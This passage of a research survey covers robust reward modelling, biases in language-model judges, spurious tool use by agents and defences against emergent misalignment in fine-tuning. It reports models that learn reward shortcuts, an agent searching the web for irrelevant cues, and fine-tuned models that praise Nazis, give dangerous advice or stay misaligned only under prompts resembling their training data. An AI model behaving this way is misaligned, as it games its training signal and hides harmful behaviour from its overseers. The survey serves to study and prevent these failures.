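| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
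| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome was slightly worse on data like its training data and clearly better on other data, as one would expect if it relied less on spurious features. However, among models that score each response separately, Crome was 3.3 points less accurate than RRM on difficult chat.

The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of N responses from the same language model. A larger N gives the reward model more opportunities to pick a response that it mistakenly scores highly. On harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses rose from 32.8% at N = 2 to 42.1% at N = 32 with the ordinary reward model. It rose less with Crome, from 32.2% to 39.4%.

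A theorem in the paper implies that the number of spurious attributes has little effect on how much edited data the method needs. The theorem assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one. But the method uses ties because improving a response often changes its length too, which conflicts with the second assumption.

### Splitting the representation

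CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, requires neither a named spurious feature nor edited responses. It converts the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into two lists of numbers, a "causal" part c and a "non-causal" part n. Only c determines the reward. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict the annotator's choice from n, and training alters n to make it fail. The full objective is

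preference loss + λ₁ K(c) + λ₂ K(n) + λ₃ × reconstruction error − λ₄ × adversary's loss.

K penalises the amount of information in each part, and the reconstruction error ensures that c and n together retain the original representation.

This objective does not distinguish a core feature from a spurious one that predicts equally well. If length predicts annotators' choices, the preference loss pushes length into c, the part that determines the reward, and the adversary pushes it out of n. Limiting the information in c counteracts this, but it can also remove a core feature that predicts weakly.

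Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causal mechanisms from preference data alone is still an open problem. They prove that c can be identified if the data come from sufficiently varied environments and the learned c has the same distribution in all of them. But the training objective does not use environments or enforce that condition, so the theorem does not show that the trained model has found the right split.

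CausalRM performed better in experiments than this objection might suggest. The researchers compared it with three other models: an ordinary reward model; GoalRM, which learns by contrasting preferred and rejected responses; and InfoRM, which compresses everything into a single part. In each pair of figures, the first is the average for datasets like the training data and the second is the average for other datasets.

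| Test | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, maths | 67.9% / 83.0% | 68.3% / 82.2% | 66.1% / 82.5% | 70.1% / 85.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy, dialogue | 70.6% / 59.7% | 71.1% / 60.7% | 70.8% / 59.8% | 72.3% / 62.3% |
| Language model's accuracy after RLHF, maths | 67.8% / 83.1% | 72.5% / 88.5% | 48.0% / 49.9% | 74.0% / 89.6% |

InfoRM did badly after RLHF partly because the language model stopped putting its final answers in the required format.

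The researchers also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected dialogue responses in training. This lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7 on test data where the phrase was unrelated to quality. Limiting the information in the two parts seems to have mattered most, because accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.0% without those limits and to 67.3% without the adversary.

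To measure length bias, they grouped correct maths solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards.

| Method | Variation of reward with length |
|---|---|
| CausalRM | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty, applied to length | 0.09 |
| ODIN, which uses separate outputs for length and quality | 0.12 |
| CausalRM without the split | 0.14 |

The alternatives penalised long solutions here, the reverse of the usual length bias. The measure also mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts. Suppose hard problems have longer solutions, and a reward model scores every solution to a hard problem two points lower. Its average reward then falls with length, even though length doesn't affect which of two solutions to the same problem it prefers. As Lamparth and colleagues note, adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes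 neither the predicted preferences nor the outcome of RLHF. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that length does not influence comparisons.

In a more convincing test, the researchers changed only a solution's final answer, from correct to wrong. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model, which shows that CausalRM was more sensitive to correctness, a core feature. An equally direct test for length would have to lengthen solutions without changing their content.

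### When length is partly a sign of quality

Responses with more useful detail are usually longer, and agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is correct. If longer responses are better on average, a perfect reward model will score them higher on average, and the unconditional penalty will treat this gap as a fault, as it did with the perfect film classifier.

*Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scores for translations, uses a better definition of length bias, which is the difference, at a given length, between the average score and the true quality. Measuring this requires quality ratings that do not depend on length. Annotators' choices may depend on it, which also weakens Wang and colleagues' conditional penalty, because the penalty uses those choices as a proxy for quality.

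Shinoda and colleagues show the effects of overcorrection by testing corrections to the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench, where the better response has the more polished style in easy pairs and the worse response has it in hard pairs. One correction, a length penalty, subtracts 0.001 points per character. Another uses regression to estimate how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Their own method, CIRM, finds neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text or three other style features, and fixes that activity at its median value.

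| Method | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Regression on length reversed the bias and left overall accuracy unchanged. CIRM avoided this trade-off for FsfairX mainly by changing very little.

The choice of evaluation also affects which correction looks best. When the researchers used FsfairX to label training data for Llama-3 8B, the length penalty had a higher length-adjusted win rate than CIRM (44.0% vs. 39.5%), but CIRM had a higher unadjusted win rate (51.2% vs. 46.9%).

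Reducing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward that subtracted points for each token. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. The researchers also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. Distinguishing them requires training a language model with the corrected reward and measuring several biases at once in its responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with such evidence.

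A correction may also fail on data unlike the data used to fit it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction for length raised one reward model's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on such a benchmark.

The three main methods differ in how they distinguish relevant features from spurious ones. Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that "true" causality means what the user believes is true, which leaves the developer to decide whether length should count. CausalRM assumes that the relevant and irrelevant factors can be separated. Crome allows some dependence on length, because a longer response can win when its added content improves an attribute on a list written by a language model. The reward model will not learn a quality from the edited pairs if the list omits it, as it might omit admitting uncertainty, and the pairs may reward padding if the list includes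 thoroughness.

The Crome paper acknowledges that the edits are imperfect. It also repeats the experiment using a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, to choose the attributes and write the edits. Crome still beat RRM, which the paper takes as a sign that Crome's strength comes from the causal method. However, Crome's lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so much of the benefit seems to depend on the language model that supplies the attributes and edits.

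### Biases in language models used as judges

Language models also judge many of the results. GPT-4 compared responses chosen with Crome and with other reward models, and Qwen3-Max did the same for language models trained with CausalRM. Such judges have many of the biases these methods are meant to remove. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work that found signs of bias in about 40% of language models' comparisons. It also cites a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both language models and people.

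Researchers usually test for these biases by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. For example, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) adds a note that 92% of reviewers found the response helpful. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labels responses as the work of an expert, an ordinary person or a language model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits differences in length when it tests for other biases, so that length does not distort the results.

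A judge can also seem accurate because its shortcut usually leads to the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that assess answers about images and favour the more informative answer, whether or not it is correct. These judges were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases, but only slightly better than chance when it was the wrong choice in half. The effect of output length on accuracy varies by dataset. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), judges generally became less accurate as outputs grew longer on three of six datasets.

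Two other judges agreed with Qwen3-Max that CausalRM's dialogue responses were better than the ordinary model's. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's quirk, but all three could share a bias. The maths results are stronger evidence because each problem has a known answer.

### Agents that learn to use tools for the wrong reason

A reward based on known answers can still teach shortcuts, because a model may reach the right answer after an unnecessary step. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from code. In each run they added an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one type, then tested the agent on maths problems with and without the cue. Because the problems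 were otherwise identical, the difference in how often the agent searched measures its reliance on the cue.

| Cue added to factual questions in training | Searches on DeepMath: with / without cue | Searches on GSM8K: with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label imitating a web index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
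| Tag reading "REFERENCE" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The agent's accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web index label and 84.4% without it. A developer who checked only the final answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches.

Adding code-like cues to the maths problems did not cause a comparable rise in unnecessary use of Python. The researchers suggest that an agent forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. To check whether the cues' meaning mattered, the researchers swapped the two kinds of cue. Code-like cues on factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points, so a cue's apparent connection to the tool also seems to matter. The explanation about competence is based on only two tasks, with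 one training run for each cue.

The cue's effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. For the instruction about tags, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but had no effect when 70% were. Each level was run only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The remedy was to reward the decision as well as the answer. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. The agent received

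1 for a correct final answer (otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls.

Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy held up. But these problems almost never require search, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well. Showing that the agent had learned when to search would also require testing it on factual questions it could not answer from memory.

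## How can fine-tuning avoid teaching a language model unwanted associations?

Yang and colleagues knew which cue they had planted in their agent's training questions. But fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset, can also teach associations that nobody planned. If the examples share an incidental trait, such as a tone or a political slant, the model may learn it along with the task and then show it on unrelated topics.

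The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of everyday questions. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it as teaching material.

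Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this contrast as confounding. The intention behind the dataset determines both the task (writing insecure code) and the persona of the writer (someone hiding flaws, or a teacher). A language model can adopt many personas, so the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

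P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) P(p | x), summed over personas p.

Fine-tuning on the hidden flaws makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt. Suppose that persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time and other personas never do. If its probability on an everyday question rises from 0.1% to 5%, harmful answers rise from 0.08% to 4%. Training on the dataset doesn't correct this, because it has no examples of the task without the persona, which methods that compare groups or sources would need.

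Later tests make the contrast with teaching material less clear. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the training requests. For GPT-4o, the rate on such prompts was only 0.3%. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions and found slightly more misalignment with the teaching version (4.5% to 8.0%) than with the original (1.8% to 5.2%). Reframing the data can therefore limit misalignment to certain contexts instead of preventing it, and may not help every model.

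### Erasing a concept from the representation

One way to stop a model using a concept is to remove the concept from z, the model's internal representation of each input. Joshi and colleagues did this for word overlap using iterative null-space projection. Each round trains a new linear classifier, or probe, to predict word overlap from z, then removes the direction the probe uses. If that direction is w, with length 1, the round replaces z with z − (w·z)w.

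*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula for the smallest linear edit that leaves no covariance between the representation and the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the edit removes a single direction. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than one that gives every case the same prediction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this property linear guardedness.

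Removing a concept with LEACE can still interfere with the task. Suppose a representation has one number for the right answer, m, and one for the concept, c. Each is +1 or −1, and they agree in 80% of cases, so their covariance is 0.6. LEACE changes (m, c) to (m − 0.6c, 0). This removes the concept's own number but makes the answer's number depend on the concept. When the answer is +1, the answer's number is 0.4 if the concept agrees and 1.6 if it does not. Veitch and colleagues' unconditional penalty has the same problem when the true rates differ between groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's condition with one that applies separately to cases with the same task label. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the representation and the label.

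Probes can do more damage. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe that maximises the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest cases, may use task features even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. This happens when the task features help to separate the cases nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin.

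Suppose the representation has two numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender, and the gender probe points along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting out that direction moves a person at (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and a person at (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). These two people differ only in gender. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number gives them the same label before the projection and different labels after it.

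Researchers tested concept removal on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, which a good removal method should leave alone. On MNLI, with negation words as the concept, repeated projection reduced these classifiers to random guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On synthetic sentences where the concept and label agreed 80% of the time, when accuracy began to drop, changing the concept already moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

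Adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe cannot predict the concept, also left some reliance on the concept. It reduced the reliance on MNLI but made no significant difference on the tweets. The experiments did not test LEACE, which does not train a probe. But the clean-classifier check applies to any removal method, and LEACE fails it in the example above.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

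Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It applies a projection during fine-tuning to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The developer first finds directions in the activations that correspond to the unwanted concept, using either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The developer then fine-tunes the model with those directions projected out, so learning to use them doesn't improve its training performance. The developer removes the projection before using the model.

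*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The developer has to decide which directions are unwanted and repeat the search for each model.

Nadaf tested a similar method while fine-tuning a model to give bad advice. Nadaf found the directions by comparing the original model's activations on identical text after telling it that the speaker was reckless or cautious. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was meant to learn, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Because the same alignment ratings determined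 both results, the experiment cannot show whether the projection removed only the broad persona or the ability to portray any bad adviser.

The form of the intervention matters too. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction during training on bad medical advice, instead of projecting the direction out. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32B model and from 24% to 50% in a 7B model, probably because the models learned to compensate for the subtraction.

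### Blocking only new reliance

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation prevents a model from using a concept even where the task legitimately needs it. Their method, GRASP, leaves the original model's use of the concept intact and prevents fine-tuning from adding to it. Nor does the developer need to name or label the trait. GRASP uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes each of the model's weight matrices and learns a simpler matrix, ΔW, to add to it. It has three stages:

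1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and save the change ΔW for every matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write each change as a sum of patterns, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of size. Each pattern responds to one direction in the matrix's input, v, and adds to one direction in its output, u. Keep only u₁ and v₁.
3. Discard the first fine-tune and train the original model again on the same data. At each step, replace each matrix's gradient G, from which the optimiser calculates its update, with G − ⟨G, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩u₁v₁ᵀ. The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries.

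Suppose a change to a 2×2 weight matrix has 6 in the top left corner, 2 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. The leading pattern is the top left entry. In the second fine-tune, a gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) therefore becomes (0, 1) and (2, 3). If the original top left weight was 4, it stays at 4, while the other three weights can still change.

The constraint is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate for AdamW, the optimiser used in the experiments, because AdamW rescales gradients and carries over earlier ones. The weight changes therefore still contained a little of the blocked pattern. In one model, the pattern's average share of the weight change's size fell from 0.718 to 0.015.

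### What the two theorems give

The theory splits each example's gradient into a part that teaches the trait and a part that teaches the task, and makes three assumptions:

- The trait is coherent. Its part of the gradient is αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ, which has the same direction for every example i and varies only in its size, αᵢ, around an average of ᾱ.
- The task is complex. Its average gradient, μ, spreads about evenly over r patterns, as insecure code might involve many kinds of flaw. Individual examples add independent noise of limited size, τ.
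- The trait is surprising. The original model did not expect it to accompany the task, so ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖, the overall size of μ, and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

The first theorem says how closely the leading pattern matches the trait, where 1 is a perfect match:

|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − a term proportional to τ/(ᾱ√N).

If r is 25 and the trait's gradient is twice as large as the task's, the lower bound on the match is 0.8, ignoring the noise term. If the trait's gradient is only a fifth as large as the task's, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. More data reduces only the noise term.

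According to the second theorem, under the same assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the trait's gradient and at most about 1/√r of the task's average gradient, which is a fifth for r = 25.

The measured weight changes satisfy the third assumption only weakly. In the model trained on bad medical advice, the leading pattern accounted for an average of 60.2% of the variance in the weight change. Even if that pattern consisted entirely of the trait, it was only about 1.2 times as large as all the other patterns combined and 2.3 times as large as the second pattern. The main error term in the proof comes from twice the ratio of the largest task pattern to the trait. If the second pattern belongs to the task, the guaranteed match is roughly 1 − 2/2.3, or 0.13. For the finance model described below, where the leading pattern was 2.8 times as large as the second, it is 0.29. The true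 match could be much better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A large leading pattern could also come from the task. If fine-tuning mainly taught a model to answer in a fixed format, the leading pattern might reflect that format, and GRASP would block it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the leading pattern and judging whether it is worth removing, but this requires some of the domain knowledge that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

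### The three experiments

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was fine-tuned on insecure code, then answered each of eight general questions 100 times. Task performance is the share of 1,000 new coding prompts for which the model wrote vulnerable code. This share was 39.9% before fine-tuning. The "labelled direction" method uses GRASP's projection, but calculates the direction from answers that a judge labelled as aligned or misaligned. An epoch is one pass through the data.

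| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Misaligned, unfiltered | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
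| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

This is GRASP's strongest result. Blocking the leading pattern eliminated the measured misalignment and barely reduced task performance, so in this case the pattern probably did carry the unwanted trait. The original misalignment rate was 59.1%, but it fell to 4.0% once incoherent answers were excluded, so the problem was smaller than the first figure suggests. With zero misaligned answers out of 800, the true rate after blocking could still be as high as about 0.4%. GRASP's advantage over CAFT in task performance depends on the third epoch, since after two epochs GRASP scored slightly below CAFT's autoencoder version.

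The labelled direction worked for one epoch, but most of the misalignment returned in the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model found new directions to encode the persona. GRASP's theorems do not rule this out, because they assume the trait's direction stays fixed throughout training. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero through three epochs, which is the evidence that it avoids the problem.

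The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. Because the task was to give bad advice, GPT-4o scored how closely answers to medical questions followed the instructions used to generate the dataset. The two ablation methods project GRASP's leading output directions out of the activations, either during fine-tuning or when the model is used.

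| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Task score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Ablation in use | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without lowering the task score. Ablation while the model was in use gave a slightly lower misalignment rate, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions and its task score fell by half. Ablation during fine-tuning had the best task score, with a misalignment rate of 1.3% compared with GRASP's 0.5%. With about 800 answers per method, those rates mean around ten misaligned answers and around four, which is too small a difference to show which method reduces misalignment more.

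In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 human-written Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and 30% neutral. They then scored the model's political leaning on topics such as healthcare and gun control from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and measured how much financial substance its advice contained.

| Model | Political lean | Financial content (0 to 5) |
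|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation in use | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP removed 55% of the rightward drift and had the best content score of the fine-tuned models, but every fine-tuned model gave less substantial financial advice than the original. By this measure, fine-tuning taught the model no useful skill, and a developer would have done better to skip it. The experiment supports the claim that GRASP limits political drift, but not that it preserves a useful skill.

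Language models also scored the results. GPT-4o classified the political lean of the training documents and then judged the drift, so any quirk in how it applies the label "right-leaning" would affect both. It also generated the medical conversations whose style it later scored. Drake and Eberstadt checked their own judge, a different model, by labelling 200 answers themselves without seeing its labels, and they agreed with it on 176.

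### Evidence from other groups

No independent test of GRASP seems to have appeared yet, but related experiments give reasons for caution. Drake and Eberstadt found a persona direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-32B and measured how much of the weight change from training on insecure code lay along it. The share was 3.7 times what chance would produce, but chance in a model of that width is one part in 5,120, so the direction accounted for less than 0.1% of the squared size of the change. The leading pattern that GRASP blocks may therefore differ from this direction, even if blocking it prevents misalignment.

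Nadaf projected persona directions out of the weight gradients instead of the activations, and misalignment hardly changed (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection). This did not test GRASP itself, because Nadaf took the directions from activations and trained fewer types of matrix. The result may even support taking the directions from the weight change, as GRASP does.

A second test by Nadaf used a method more like GRASP's. It prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions shared by the weight changes of three misaligned models. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request, while blocking random directions did not have this effect. GRASP may have done better because it instead uses the leading pattern from a first run on the same data, separately for each matrix, but only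 a direct replication could settle this.

The results of both studies may also not carry over to other kinds of fine-tuning. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests, LoRA on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, but updating all the weights on the same data produced only 0.3%. With bad medical advice, both methods produced more than 20%. GRASP's experiments used only LoRA, so they do not show whether a single pattern would capture the trait when all the weights are trained.

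### Newer alternatives

*BLOCK-EM* uses a penalty to prevent new reliance on a trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) first compare a model with a misaligned version of it, using a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ. They keep 20 features that can both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they add

λ × average of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

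to the loss, where zₖ is the activity of feature k and zₖ⁰ is its activity in the original model. This is the version for features that rise with misalignment, and the signs are reversed for features that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

Across six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and task performance by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. The penalised features came from a model trained only on bad financial advice, so they carried over to other tasks. But misalignment returned after more epochs of training, even with strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced this to other features in the same layer, and penalising those as well kept misalignment lower. Longer training is therefore an important test for GRASP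 too.

Some alternatives need no causal account of the trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared five kinds of defence in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). A penalty on any departure from the original model's predictions prevented misalignment but also made unfamiliar harmless tasks harder to learn. The best defence overall was to mix in ordinary instruction data, choosing examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. Removing refusals from these examples helped keep the model's answers coherent.

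Stopping training early may also help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models that became misaligned had on average learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. The paper considers CAFT's trade-off better than that of early stopping, but notes that CAFT requires the extra work of analysing each model.

Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to misbehave to every training example, so that training pushes the model less towards adopting the trait generally. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests, this reduced misalignment on the standard questions from 4.75% to zero. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that the trait could remain hidden. After training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking.

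Mixing in harmless data had a similar weakness. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the coding examples. GRASP's result of zero on insecure code comes from the standard questions, so it does not rule out misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

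## Do causal methods beat simpler ones in independent comparisons?

Like GRASP, many causal methods lack an independent test. Most results come from researchers comparing their own method with others, which can favour the new method if they tune it more carefully. In broader comparisons, well-tuned ordinary training usually does about as well as causal methods on standard benchmarks, although causal methods sometimes win clearly when a spurious correlation is very strong and then breaks down.

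### Simpler remedies and the labels they need

Several remedies use recorded values of the spurious feature but no causal graph. One is reweighting, which gives more weight to examples with rare combinations of label and spurious feature. Makar and colleagues combined it with their penalty.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training cases into groups by label and spurious feature, then minimises the highest average loss among the groups. In the shop's example, ordinary training selects the sentiment model, and group DRO the detail model, which makes fewer errors in its worst group.

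This method can fail when a large network memorises a small group, because the group's training loss falls to zero without the network learning the core feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes two precautions. One is strong regularisation. The other is to add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of cases in the group and C is a tunable constant, so the addition for a group of 8 is seven times as large as for a group of 392.

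Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits only the network's final layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The assumption is that ordinary training has already taught the network to detect the core features, but that the final layer gives them too little weight.

| Method | Cases that need a label for the spurious feature |
|---|---|
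| Ordinary training | None |
| Reweighting | All training cases |
| Group DRO | All training and validation cases |
| Last-layer retraining | Enough cases to build a small balanced set |

Just Train Twice needs no such labels for the training data, because it relies on the first model's mistakes instead.

### A comparison with eight minority images

Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and DFR with three methods built on tools for explaining a model's predictions. None of the three uses a causal graph, but each resembles a method from earlier sections:

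- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature and projects it out.
- RR-ClArC adds the penalty λ(∇f · v)², where v is that direction and ∇f is the slope of the model's output with respect to its activations. The penalty is zero if a small step along v leaves the output unchanged.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the edit altered only something spurious, and the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

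The study therefore tests counterfactual examples, concept removal and a sensitivity penalty. It does not test Veitch and colleagues' graph-based penalties or AutoACER.

The researchers used five image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
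| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split in one class and had the same value in 98% of the images in the other. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles, a real dataset of 1,507 images, kept its natural imbalance.

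They first trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, in the ordinary way on each version, then applied every method to that same network. The table shows their average results using the true labels for the spurious feature. The first figure in each pair is the mean accuracy across the four groups, and the second is worst-group accuracy.

| Method | All nine versions | Three medical versions |
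|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% / 22.3% | 67.7% / 33.1% |
| DFR | 68.8% / 35.8% | 75.9% / 51.4% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% / 48.4% | 77.6% / 65.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% / 47.9% | 76.7% / 64.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% / 60.5% | 78.7% / 63.4% |
| CFKD | 84.1% / 63.4% | 79.3% / 49.6% |

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine versions, but most of its advantage came from the squares and the celebrity photographs. On the medical images, its lead over group DRO was under two points, and its worst-group accuracy was the lowest of the five methods. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it did not improve mean group accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy there fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO reached 75.6%. The researchers could not find the cause, because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic takes a specialist.

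The comparison also favoured CFKD in some ways. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so this was not an independent test of the winning method. CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on a balanced version of the data, and the other methods had no such source of information. DFR did not have the held-out data that its developers recommend. It refitted the final layer on 32 images from the original training set (372 for Follicles), and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost nothing to correct. CFKD also retrained only the final layer, but on symmetric Squares it reached 94.5% and DFR 52.1%, which suggests that the additional data made the difference. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and came second with 82.7%.

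The results are therefore good evidence that counterfactual examples help when minority cases are extremely scarce and a reliable teacher is available. Earlier studies had found that group DRO and DFR work well with hundreds of minority cases.

### Choosing a model with too little validation data

Each method has settings, such as λ or the layer where it intervenes. Developers usually try many settings and keep the model that does best on validation data. If a minority group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time on that group has a 25% chance of getting both images right, so about 25 out of 100 such models would get a perfect score. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of missing at least one.

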